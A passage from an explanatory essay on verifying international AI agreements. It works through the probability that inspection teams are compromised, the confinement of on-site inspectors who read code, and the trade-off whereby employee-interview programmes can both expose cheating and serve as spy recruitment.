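*Shared logs* would record who entered, when, with whom, and which devices they touched. The INF teams signed their reports jointly, and each side kept an original. The data centre could also send both governments a hash of the log every evening, so that nobody could later rewrite an entry unnoticed.

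### Four inspectors, one traitor

A simple calculation shows what a larger team can and can't do. Suppose that each member has a 10 per cent chance of secretly working for someone else, independently of the others. For a team of four, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 per cent,

and the chance that all four are is

0.1⁴ = 0.01 per cent.

Each extra member makes it more likely that somebody leaks, and less likely that nobody is left to report a theft.

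| Team size | At least one compromised | All compromised | All compromised, if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 57% | 0.000001% | 5.0% |

In the last column, the risks to each inspector are no longer independent. Each member still has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, but half of that now comes from a shared source, such as an employer or an allied government, that compromises either the whole team or none of it. The chance that all four are compromised rises from 0.01 to 5 per cent, about 500 times as high, and adding more people barely lowers it. Four inspectors of different nationalities who all work for the same contractor may therefore offer little more protection than one inspector.

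Splitting the team into pairs also weakens it. If members are compromised independently, the chance that both people in a given pair are compromised is 1 per cent, so the chance that at least one of two pairs is entirely compromised is about 2 per cent. That is 200 times the chance that all four members are compromised. Reshuffling the pairs every day makes it harder for two people to conspire, but any two compromised members will eventually work together. The chance that a team of four has at least two compromised members is about 5 per cent. Keeping all four within sight of one another avoids the problem but slows inspections.

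The best size for an inspection team depends on what the prover needs to prevent. One person can memorise a design choice or a floor plan without colleagues noticing, so it is better if fewer people see it. Planting a device or breaking a seal takes time and movement, which witnesses can catch. A prover could therefore let one or two inspectors into the most sensitive room while the rest watch them through a window from which the screens can't be seen. The Chemical Weapons Convention's provision for admitting individual inspectors is a precedent for limiting entry this way.

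The 10 per cent is only an example. The prover should use 100 per cent for inspectors openly sent by a rival government, so the calculation applies only to inspectors from elsewhere.

### Staff who live on site or talk to the other side

Some checks would require inspectors to read the prover's code. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to tell permitted AI work from forbidden work by its power use and network traffic. Inspectors would read the code for a limited time, confirm that the machines were doing what the prover claimed, and record the measurements. Later they could compare new measurements with the recorded ones without seeing the code, but they would have to read it again if the work changed substantially.

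Anyone who has read the code knows much of what a thief would want. Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors who live on site and have little contact with their home country, or using a neutral party. They propose the same limited contact for the staff of a shared data centre that both sides trust. Votkinsk shows that people will accept some confinement. An American nurse who worked there in the early 1990s described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres, who had to ask a day in advance to leave and needed an escort. But the INF protocol guaranteed them telephone lines to their embassy, whereas inspectors who had read a rival's code would need to have little contact with home for as long as the code remained valuable.

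Scher and Thiergart also propose gates that both sides monitor, so that nobody can take chips out unnoticed. The prover would want the inspectors' security cameras to point at the racks and away from screens and keyboards.

Baker and colleagues put more weight on the prover's own employees, who could reveal cheating. The prover would regularly send staff to a building secured by the verifier, where each could talk in private. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the prover couldn't tell who had reported something. An employee could also check the employer's declarations on a computer, with a representative of each side in the room but unable to see the screen. Rewards, and perhaps asylum, would encourage people to come forward.

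To a prover worried about theft, this programme looks much like a way to recruit spies. It would give a rival's officers regular private meetings with the engineers who know the secrets, and a legitimate reason to offer them money. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of selling a secret when asked in private, the chance that at least one would do so is 94 per cent. The same arithmetic makes the programme useful to the verifier, which needs only one honest witness.

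Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to agreed questions and have employees tell the prover if an interviewer pressed for technical details. They also suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers. The agreed questions protect the prover only if the employee reports the breach, and an employee who has accepted an offer won't. A safer version would use a third-country interviewer and send the verifier only the answers to the agreed questions, on a form with no space for anything else.
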